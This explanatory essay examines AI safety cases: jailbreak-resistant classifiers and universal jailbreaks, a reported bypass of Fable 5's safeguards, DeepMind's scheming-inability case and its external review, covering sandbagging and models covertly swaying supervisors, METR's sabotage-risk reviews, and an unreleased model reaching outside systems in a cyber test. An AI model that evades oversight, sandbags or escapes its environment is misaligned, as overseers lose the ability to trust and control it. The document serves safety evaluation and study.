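The added risk is the number of attempts per year, times the harm from each success, times how much the assistant's availability raises the average chance of success. The average includes attackers who give up early.

In a constructed example, attackers make 10 attempts a year and each success causes 1,000 deaths. Getting past the safeguards triples the time an attacker needs in one version and only doubles it in the other.

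| Days the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No assistant | Unprotected | Time tripled | Time doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 30% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 180 | 20% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.6% | 1% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.13% | 1% | 0.18% | 0.32% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 13 | 100 | 18 | 32 |

With the time tripled, someone willing to spend 90 days gets only as far as they would have in 30 with the unprotected assistant, so their chance falls from 1% to 0.2%. The release adds 5 expected deaths a year instead of 87. If the developer's limit is 10, the safeguards are good enough. But if the red team was less skilled than real attackers, and the safeguards really only double the time, the release adds 19 expected deaths a year and the case fails.

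Clymer and colleagues describe this as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs and some false assumptions. They want developers to choose inputs that err towards overstating the risk, though they worry that an overly conservative model will produce repeated false alarms. The model can also understate the risk. If the safeguards waste enough of an attacker's time, the formula gives an attacker who uses the assistant a lower chance of success than one who doesn't. A real attacker would presumably stop using the assistant, so a developer shouldn't count the difference as a reduction in risk.

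The calculation is useful even with poor inputs. A developer that has only a red-team report knows that its safeguards are "hard to break". To use the table, it must also consider how hard to break they need to be for this particular threat.

### Where a safeguards argument can fail

Weak elicitation is still a defeater, because a developer that underestimates what the assistant can do without safeguards will also underestimate what it can do with them. A safeguards argument also has its own defeaters, such as a poorly motivated red team. Testers who own shares in the company have a reason not to break its product, and any tester can lose interest. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring people with a record of breaking safeguards, paying them large bonuses for success, giving them no stake in the release, and replacing those who do much worse than the other testers.

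A more serious problem is that attackers can share what they find. The effort curves describe attackers who each get past the safeguards on their own. Once somebody posts a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets nearly any request past the safeguards, the effort drops for everyone the same day. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by making the safeguards fail suddenly and completely. In their example, attackers still need time to do the work, so the risk takes three months to exceed the limit, and a developer that reacts within one month is fast enough.

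That result depends on the harm being slow. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if an attacker could cause a disaster within days, and that such a safety case is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause harm. This probably excludes many cyberattacks, since someone who obtains one working attack can use it the same day.

The case also covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It assumes that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove the safeguards. The blog post on load-bearing safeguards disputes this kind of assumption. Anyone who steals a model's weights can easily switch off the safeguards, and the post argues that theft is a much larger problem than misuse through an API. It also objects that Anthropic's security standard left out many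 insiders, an exception the company added shortly before it had to meet the standard.

Several layers of protection can share a weakness. OpenAI reports that the model behind ChatGPT agent responded safely to 88% of a set of very challenging prompts. A first filter caught 96% of biology-related content, and a second caught 84% of the dangerous material in another difficult set. If the layers failed independently, about 2.4% of the challenging prompts would get a dangerous answer past all three (12.1% unsafe responses × 19.6% missed by the filters). But the figures come from different test sets, and wording that gets past the model may well get past the filters too. The true rate could be far higher for one effective technique and far lower for ordinary attempts.

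### Anthropic's argument for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes a less mathematical argument for its safeguards. It maintains that nobody can yet confidently quantify the risk of catastrophe from AI-assisted weapons. Anthropic instead aimed to put "significant obstacles" in the most likely paths to harm. It assumed that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and it focused most on attackers who use a publicly known universal jailbreak.

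The main protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check prompts and answers and block dangerous ones. In a public challenge against an earlier version, 339 people got a harmful answer to the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight. Those four each needed at least 33 hours, and they averaged about 50. The answers they got were usually less detailed than an unprotected model's.

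Fifty hours is little more than a working week, not much for someone planning a project of several months. So the argument can't rest on the effort required alone. It also relies on most attackers being less skilled than those four people, on each new question taking further work, and on the company finding and fixing the jailbreak. There is some good evidence that companies can do the last of these. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of the first half of its recorded attacks, the success rate of the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training the new classifier took less than an hour, though putting one into service could take days.

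The evidence from the challenge is less direct than it looks. The questions were about chemical weapons, whereas the classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones. The released classifiers were also smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and Anthropic acknowledges that they might be easier to get past. In Anthropic's tests, however, the new classifiers blocked 98.3% of attacks that had worked before, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had held up well.

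Anthropic expected that highly effective public jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Even one day in ten adds up to about 18 days over six months, and a patient attacker could save questions for those days. Anthropic expects the answers on those days to be somewhat degraded, which would reduce the risk. It also acknowledges that its protection is weaker against attackers who need only brief help. Because Anthropic states these judgements openly, readers can assess and dispute them.

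### A model restricted, released, suspended and restored

Events in 2026 tested this kind of argument in public. By April, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability was beyond doubt. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for the model on 7 April, although it did not intend to release the model to the public. Anthropic gave access only to selected technology partners, through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software before other developers built models with similar hacking ability.

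This restriction changes the safety case's top claim. The developer now only has to argue that the model is safe with a short list of organisations that have reasons to protect their systems, rather than with anyone who has an account. The evidence about capability stays the same, but the most important side-claims are now about vetting the partners and keeping the weights secure.

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on one new model. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that blocked dangerous cybersecurity requests. To leave a margin for error, the company set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless as well. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, company staff, government testers and private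 companies had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find narrower ones.

One safety case broke within three days of release. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a second model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

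Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same exploit code, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also says it trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless coding work. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day. The Decoder notes that Mythos 5 remained limited to a group of approved American organisations.

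A safety case for releasing Fable 5 would have needed at least two premises about the safeguards. The first is that the classifiers block the cyber tasks they are meant to block, which Amazon's researchers disproved for one technique and one kind of task. The second is that whatever gets past the classifiers gives attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison supports this second premise, and it strengthened the case more than the new classifier did. Stopping one known technique is weak evidence that a classifier will stop the next one. But if a bypass exposes only abilities that older models already offer, the added risk is small whether or not anyone blocks it.

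Anthropic made the comparison, and it wanted to make its product available again. The comparison covers only the bypass in the report. It also measures Fable 5 against recent models, so it can't show that the bypass was harmless compared with the time before such models existed. Anthropic adds that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Techzine, an outside publication, considered the bypass minor at most and the government's response disproportionate, but acknowledged that it knew very little about the details.

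A third premise, that narrow jailbreaks would be tolerated, also failed. Anthropic had accepted in advance that they would occur, but the government had not agreed to tolerate them, and nobody had settled how serious a bypass had to be to justify withdrawing the model. Anthropic argued that a general policy of withdrawing models over findings this narrow would halt essentially all new releases by leading developers. That is plausible, but the officials had to judge an unfamiliar report about a model that its own developer had described as exceptionally dangerous without safeguards.

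Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would score low on the first and probably on the second, but it might score high on the third, since Techzine reports that the prompt was very simple. The proposal doesn't yet explain how to combine the four scores, which will matter most in cases like this one, where some may be low and others high. Even so, it is better to agree on a rough scale before a release than to argue about severity afterwards.

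### Removing the knowledge instead

A developer can also try to weaken the model itself by removing dangerous material, such as instructions for cyberattacks, from the training data. In a hypothetical example, this lowers a model's score on a hacking test from 90% to 80%, while the company's previous model scored 30%.

The filtering doubles the model's failure rate, from 10% to 20%, but a model that still scores 80% can't support an inability argument on that test, and it remains far more capable than its predecessor. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains why developers can't expect too much from filtering. Defenders and ordinary programmers need much of the same knowledge as attackers, so a developer can't remove it all without ruining the model. A model can also piece a dangerous ability together from harmless material.

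Removing knowledge has an advantage over Fable 5's classifiers because the change stays in the weights when someone downloads them. But the Forum warns that people can get around such measures by supplying the missing material in a prompt or by training the model further. A developer that wants to use filtering as evidence should therefore spend a modest sum retraining the filtered model on attack material, as an attacker would, and report the score after that. If the model in the example had public weights, its 80% would be closer to a minimum than a maximum.

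### Keeping the case current

A safeguards argument goes out of date faster than an inability argument because it depends on what attackers currently know. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team work continuously and the developer keep estimating the risk a month ahead, so in effect the case expires every month unless new evidence renews it. In its 2025 report, Anthropic uses a longer period, promising to reassess the whole argument at least once a year and to investigate and correct any significant change in its assumptions within 30 days.

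A fixed expiry date catches slow changes that nobody would report as an incident, but the developer also needs triggers for review when changes happen faster. Anthropic lists several events that should prompt a reassessment before it goes ahead: a new model, an existing model in a new product, or a new form of access that makes the safeguards harder to enforce, such as letting customers retrain the model. OpenAI adds changes outside the company, including more hostile relations between states and the spread of laboratories that do experiments for remote customers.

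The most useful triggers are tied to assumptions that somebody can monitor. One of Anthropic's triggers is the price of a jailbreak. The company pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report universal jailbreaks for weapons questions, and it watches black markets for signs that they are worth more. If a criminal would pay $100,000, the most skilled people may stop reporting what they find, and a month with few reports would no longer be good evidence that such jailbreaks are rare.

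With invented figures, a developer's list could look like this:

| Assumption | What the developer watches | Reopen the case if | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker needs weeks of help | New threat research and trials with people | Novices in a trial get dangerous help within two days | Block the whole topic until experts have reviewed it |
| Breaking the safeguards takes a skilled person 50 hours | Continuous red-teaming | Anyone does it in under 20 | Retrain the classifiers |
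| Public jailbreaks last less than a day | Forums and black markets | One still works after three days | Limit the model to verified customers |
| Nobody outside has the weights | Access records and network traffic | The company can't explain a large transfer | Cut the connection and tell the authorities |

Each row needs a deadline, a person with the power to act, and a rule for when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI adopted a strict rule of this kind for its internal systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cyber test. eWeek reports that if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is a false alarm, the company halts the process. OpenAI also paused its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards. It estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, which gives a rough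 indication of what it costs to monitor such an assumption.

Keeping records is also part of the burden. Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it store their data for 30 days so that it can study jailbreaks after they happen. That is long enough to investigate most bypasses, but an attacker's project could last for months. Unless monitoring flags something early, records of the first stages may be gone by the time anyone looks.

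### When nobody can take the model back

All these responses work only if the developer still controls the model. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within hours because every user reached it through computers that Anthropic or its partners ran. Once the weights are public, the developer can't ban an account, repair a classifier or switch the model off. One person can remove the safeguards and share the modified model, and then anyone can avoid them with almost no effort. If the weights were public in the example by Clymer and colleagues, the claims about correcting problems within a month and keeping the safeguards in place would both be false from the first day.

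The developer would have to rely on other arguments. It could show that the model falls well short of the capability, using tests on retrained versions and allowing for years of better tools. It could argue that society's defences are strong enough, for instance because AI has already helped utilities repair their software. Clymer and colleagues point out that their calculation can include such defences as a lower chance of success or less harm from each attack. Or the developer could argue that attackers already have access to an equally capable model, although that could stop being true if the model's owner can withdraw it.

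None of these arguments works if there is much doubt about whether the model has the capability. A developer that can't rule out the capability can still release the model through an API with safeguards, as happened with Opus 4. But it should normally refuse to release the weights publicly, because a later test proving the capability would come too late.

A developer can reduce the danger by offering a model through an API first and publishing the weights only after outsiders have had time to attack it. Two weeks would have been enough to catch a bypass like the one in Fable 5, which was found in three days. But outsiders who can only send prompts to a model can't discover what it could do after retraining, so the developer should also let some of them retrain it before publishing the weights.

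## Having outsiders test the argument

Outsiders can retrain a model before release to check what it can do. They can also check the reasoning in the developer's safety case, which may fail even if every test result is accurate. In the most detailed public example, a team of outsiders spent three months trying to break Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims of its own. DeepMind made this argument in a safety case included in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, published in May 2025. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes the review. Stephen Barrett, who led the team, had also led the 2025 work on ranking defeaters and estimating confidence.

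### DeepMind's two branches

The case combines two claims:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to use them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that level of stealth, or it lacks sufficient awareness.

If both claims are true, the conclusion follows, because the model is missing at least one thing it would need.

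DeepMind argued that a model would need stealth because ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their company, and an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. To support its claim about Gemini, DeepMind gave the model 16 simulated tasks, five for stealth and eleven for awareness, in which it could have acted covertly or exploited facts about its own situation. DeepMind took the poor scores as evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities.

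The word "or" makes the second claim easier to support. Suppose DeepMind were 90% confident that the model lacked the stealth and 90% confident that it lacked the awareness, and the two judgements were independent. It could then be 99% confident that the model lacked at least one. But if either ability were dangerous by itself, DeepMind would have to show that the model lacked both, and it could be only 81% confident of that. The reviewers thought that either could be dangerous by itself, and recommended arguing that the model lacks both.

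### How the review worked

Six people each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its top claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Some of the team had never worked on a safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of the paper's authors, Robin Bloomfield, helped create.

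The work went in this order:

1. The team studied safety cases, the notation and Assurance 2.0.
2. Each person read DeepMind's case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that the first person to speak wouldn't steer the rest.
3. The team asked what the case covered and which decision it was for, then checked its structure and logic.
4. They drew a model of the whole system, including the software, tools and people around the AI.
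5. They brainstormed ways the system could cause severe harm and worked out four of them.
6. Working in parallel, they weighed the test evidence, read the literature that DeepMind had cited and looked for counterexamples.
7. They brainstormed arguments against the case and developed the best three into counter-cases.

Once the team had pooled everyone's doubts, their notes from the second step already contained much of what they later reported. When they returned to those notes at the end, they found several good points they had never followed up, including that a model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

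### Terms and boundaries

The reviewers needed a definition of "severe harm" before they could test the claim that the model would not cause it. DeepMind hadn't defined the term in the safety case, and in other work it had left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers drew on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale to define it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Basic situational awareness" and "top human-level stealth" had no precise definitions either.

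The setting was just as unclear. DeepMind wrote that the case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If it meant all employees, the model might be writing code for Android or Google Cloud, where a mistake could affect billions of people.

The reviewers modeled the system as eleven components, and DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of them, the language model. The others can supply abilities that the language model lacks. If an engineer pastes a description of the company's network into a prompt, the language model doesn't need to work out where it is. Software that splits a job into many harmless-looking steps could likewise hide their combined effect.

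Some routes to harm don't involve scheming. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer gives a coding assistant too much access, a colleague approves its plausible changes, and Google's cloud service fails under normal load. The top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", seems broad enough to cover such an accident, but the supporting argument covers only scheming.

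### Does severe harm require great stealth?

Barrett and colleagues looked for cases in which people caused severe harm without deceiving anyone. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

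Knight Capital isn't a counterexample under the reviewers' own definition, since the loss was less than half the $1 billion it requires. The CrowdStrike accident does refute DeepMind's supporting claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It is relevant to an argument about scheming even though nobody at CrowdStrike was scheming, because a hostile model could submit a change that looks like an honest mistake and would have to get it past human reviewers only once. That requires some stealth, though not necessarily the skill of the best human saboteurs. The accident doesn't show how likely such a change is to get through, so it doesn't establish that the risk is high.

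DeepMind wrote that expert consensus supported its view that a model would need basic situational awareness, and it cited two works. One of them also discusses ways AI systems can go wrong without such awareness. The reviewers checked the sources, which a busy executive probably would not have done, and concluded that they show awareness matters for safety and comes in degrees, but not that "basic" awareness is the right threshold.

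### How far the tests support the claim

The reviewers used the reasoning behind likelihood ratios to weigh the results. But they gave their ratings in words because they thought any numbers would be highly subjective and many of the tests overlapped.

The reviewers rated the evidence "moderate" for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the relevant stealth or awareness on DeepMind's tasks. They rated it "weak" for the claim that the model lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Nine of the eleven awareness tests measured nearly the same thing, so the reviewers counted all eleven as about three distinct tests. Only two of the five stealth tests gave much support. The model might also have failed some tasks because it was bad at planning or using tools, and those failures would be little evidence about its stealth or awareness.

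The two reviewers who did this work found that it forced them to examine the evidence carefully, but that the ratings themselves were not directly useful. The ratings seem more useful than that, because the drop from "moderate" to "weak" shows an executive that the argument loses support in the step from the tasks to the workplace.

### Known doubts left open

The reviewers' published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already named. It had warned, for example, that the model might be sandbagging, that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy, and that a company might oversee AI less strictly than people because oversight costs money. DeepMind deserves credit for disclosing these doubts, but it did not resolve them, or estimate the risk they posed and explain why it was acceptable. It wrote that the case would still hold in the near future, and the reviewers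 had to guess that it considered the remaining risk tolerable.

DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months. The reviewers objected that companies want models to understand their surroundings, plan ahead and predict what people think, because these abilities make a better product. A developer relying on this case would therefore be trying to build the abilities that would make its main premise false. The developer should at least state which test result would end the case early.

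### Three counter-cases

The reviewers' counter-cases don't try to show that Gemini would cause severe harm. They argue that DeepMind had not shown that it wouldn't.

The counter-case about evaluations combines the possibility of sandbagging with the narrowness of the tests and the missing description of the system. It also includes the objection that engineers often require a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems that can do severe harm, which nobody can demonstrate by testing a black box. Even under perfect test conditions, that would take about three billion attempts without a failure. DeepMind never claimed such a low probability, so this objection shows only that the tests couldn't meet the strictest engineering standards. The sandbagging objection is more damaging, because a model with the abilities in question might be able to hide them.

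Another counter-case concerns human oversight. DeepMind did not describe who checks the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can switch it off. An AI system can produce more than anyone has time to read, and many copies can make the same mistake at once. In DeepMind's tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. This is direct evidence that an AI can influence its human supervisors, although test subjects may be less careful than engineers protecting a live system.

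The remaining counter-case is that test scores can't justify a release without evidence about the company. If staff update the model after testing, the scores may no longer apply. If the model can change the testing software, the scores may be wrong. The company also needs someone with the authority to resist commercial pressure, and competent staff who can report problems without fear of blame. The reviewers think a gap in any of these areas is enough to undermine the case. That standard is too strict for a model that is far from dangerous, but reasonable for one that writes code across Google.

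### If it was only research

Barrett and colleagues judged the case by the standards they would apply to a release decision, but acknowledged that they didn't know whether DeepMind had used it for one. If the paper was purely research, several of their objections are much weaker. A researcher exploring a new kind of argument doesn't need to log every hazard or prove that the company has a good safety culture. A researcher can also name a doubt and leave it for later, because publishing a paper doesn't require anybody to accept the risk.

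The objections to the stealth premise still hold. DeepMind wrote the argument as a template, with "model X" and "deployment Y" as placeholders, so other developers could copy a false premise into their own safety cases. Two other faults matter in either setting: the top claim is broader than the argument for it, and overlapping tests are treated as separate evidence.

DeepMind has a reasonable defence. It stated its argument far more explicitly than most developers do, released its tests, and told readers to take the human scores "with a pinch of salt". The reviewers understood from the company that it had kept its top claim wide deliberately, because it assumed oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The published review contains no separate reply from the company,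 so its answers to objections such as the CrowdStrike example aren't public.

But DeepMind also cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where it reported that the model had not reached the alert threshold. That makes it hard to treat the paper as research alone. The timing, however, suggests that the paper was not written to support the release. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes a safety report that appeared weeks after the model's spring release, and the paper came out even later, though DeepMind may have had the results earlier. Most likely, it was a research paper that the company also found useful as reassurance. A sentence stating which decision, if any, the case supported would have resolved much of this uncertainty.

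### METR and Anthropic

METR has worked much more closely with Anthropic. By November 2026, METR's *Updates* page listed five reviews of the company's risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the full draft and the version with passages removed, so the reviewers could see what would be withheld from the public. In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic had revised it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, but that more analysis would have helped in places.

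The next review was harsher. Anthropic had argued in February that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. The company had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

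METR accepted the conclusion because of newer evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. In the language of defeaters, METR undercut Anthropic's argument without rebutting its claim. The criticism matters even though the conclusion stood, because the company might reach the wrong answer if it used the same weak survey for a stronger model.

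This review also shows the benefit of the developer's help. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic shared additional non-public material for it, and METR also used non-public information from an earlier review. DeepMind's reviewers had to build their own definition of harm and model of the system, which took time they could have spent on the argument.

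Anthropic's next report covered its models as of July. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* dates it to 14 August 2026 and notes that the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) opens with a claim similar to DeepMind's, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic adds further claims, including that its protections would probably prevent a catastrophe from misalignment it already knows about. These additions make the argument less dependent on tests of stealth but give reviewers more to check.

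METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report under very different conditions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. According to thezvi's summary, METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

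Anthropic also supplied extensive private data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This disagreement is more useful than a general complaint about method because crossing a threshold is supposed to change what the company does.

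### What outsiders may see and publish

Shortly before Anthropic and OpenAI announced new terms for outside assessors, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. A later Reuters article, which NDTV carried as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, describes the three levels of access that Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026. In November, OpenAI described its arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares both arrangements with the lightweight review, which METR had agreed to under older terms.

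| Arrangement | What the outsiders see | Publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's lightweight review, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto it | Anthropic could remove anything but removed nothing |
| Anthropic's first level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve it | Part of the approval |
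| Anthropic's second level | More information | No approval needed | Allowed, but the outsiders can challenge them publicly |
| Anthropic's third level: six METR staff | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | No approval needed | Narrow categories only; METR can challenge them publicly |
| OpenAI's assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | Whatever falls within an agreed scope | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay | Confidential information |

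The right to challenge a redaction matters because a reader of a censored report can't tell whether the missing passage was a server address or the main evidence against release. For the November review, METR could say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on it. OpenAI's right to request delays could matter just as much, because a critical review that arrives a month after launch can't affect the decision to release.

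Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the company thinks outside evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The comparison is weakest on independence, because Anthropic and OpenAI, which both work with METR, choose their assessors, while a bank doesn't choose its regulator. An assessor that expects to need access again has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody pressures it.

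Six assessors also can't read everything. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell warns that they will spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents and will still leave something unreviewed. A safety case could reduce this problem by listing the documents its conclusion depends on.

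The companies also have a real reason for caution, because every outsider with a copy of their secrets gives attackers another target. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. This risk is a good reason to have reviewers work on company computers, but not to let the company approve their conclusions.

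### What a reviewer needs

The DeepMind review ends with several pages of things a developer should provide. Reviewers could do without some of them, but they need a precise claim, the decision it supports, the exact version of the system and a description of where and how people will use it. The developer should also supply the argument in a structured form, its known defeaters and the reasons for accepting any that remain. Without this material, reviewers have to fill in much of the safety case themselves and end up criticising their own guesses instead of the developer's argument.

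For a case that relies on capability tests, reviewers also need the prompts, tools and pass marks, the developer's reasons for choosing those pass marks, and a record of its attempts to detect sandbagging. Ideally they could rerun the tests. If they can't, they should at least see a representative sample of transcripts, including some near-misses. If the developer has to withhold material, it should state that the material exists and which claim relies on it.

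Reviewers need access to the developer's staff nearly as much as to its files. Barrett and colleagues think that with a responsive developer they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing information and saved weeks of work. They also suggest naming the company as the author of a safety case, because criticism is easier to give and to accept when it isn't aimed at a named employee.

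### Four person-months and a release schedule

The review of DeepMind's case appeared about eleven months after the case was published, and about seven months after the end of the four-month period the case was meant to cover. Even if the reviewers had started on the day of publication, their three months of work would have taken up most of that period. METR was faster, but its reviews of Anthropic's August report took 67 and 83 days to appear. By then METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

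The delay came more from part-time work than from the amount of work. Six people working full time could do four person-months in about three weeks. A single METR employee spent three weeks on a smaller task, attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring, and found several new vulnerabilities. But METR had only ten business days with Mythos 5.1, and the DeepMind review was a single round. A developer that fixes the faults and sends the case back will need a second round, so a four-person-month review is too slow if it starts when the model is ready to launch.

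METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing a single model at release. It piloted this approach with four companies in early 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) explains that the companies had no right to approve the publication, but cautions that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Regular assessments let reviewers keep what they learn about a company instead of starting again with each model. However, the assessments can miss a sudden jump in ability that happens between them, so the developer also needs a rule for calling the reviewers back early.

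Much of the argument doesn't depend on the final scores. The reviewers could have found the undefined terms, the unclear setting and the CrowdStrike counterexample before DeepMind ran any tests. So a developer could have outsiders review the claim, the list of threats, the choice of tasks and the pass marks while the model is still in training. When the results arrive, the reviewers would need to check only the tests, the elicitation and anything that has changed, which is much more realistic in two or three weeks.

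## Whether requiring safety cases improves release decisions

Outside reviewers can improve a particular safety case, but whether developers should be required to write one is a separate question. Safety engineers debated it long before AI, mostly after accidents, and AI researchers have since raised further objections.

### Paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft built in the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

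The Nimrod had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry that published *The Nimrod Review* (2009), described the case's failings to a conference of nuclear engineers in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the manufacturers took four years to write it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the Nimrod's home base helped to write it, and very few people there knew it existed. It left 40% of the risks without a proper resolution, including the one that killed the crew, and never dealt with the missing fire suppression. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session. The fatal risk was an unresolved defeater, so the case's top claim had no support.

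Haddon-Cave calls this "paper safety". Consultants wrote long documents partly to justify their invoices, and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. They also assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but not whether the argument was sound. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already heard that auditors concentrated on paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate.

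Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but rename it a "risk case". It would be short, the armed services would write it themselves, and the people who flew and maintained the aircraft would have a major role. The services would have to confirm only that they were keeping the risks as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British legal standard. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. They also complain that Clymer and colleagues revived the term for a document to be reviewed alongside a safety case, when Haddon-Cave meant it as a replacement.

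The best defence of safety cases is that the Nimrod safety case never faced a proper regulator. Hopkins (2012), in *Explaining “Safety Case”*, points out that it was approved internally, at a "customer acceptance conference". He thinks a safety case regime will almost certainly fail unless a competent, independent regulator examines the cases. According to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, the project did have an independent adviser, QinetiQ, but an adviser lacks a regulator's power to refuse approval.

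That defence is little reassurance about AI, because frontier developers also approve their own safety arguments. Oversight by a regulator doesn't prevent excessive paperwork. In June 2026, about 30 senior practitioners from hazardous industries and their regulators met to discuss the problem. Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation* reports that offshore safety cases are now 400 to 800 pages long, and that very few of the workers they protect will ever read one. Operators are reluctant to revise them because doing so reopens questions already settled with the regulator. Despite these problems, nobody at the meeting argued for less regulation.

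The Nimrod disaster shows that a safety case can give false comfort, but it doesn't show that the crew would have been safer without one. Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable" in 2017. A simple check on a safety case is to ask the developer what it changed because of the case. The case was probably just paperwork if nobody can name a test the developer repeated, a safeguard it added or a release it restricted.

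### Arguing towards a conclusion

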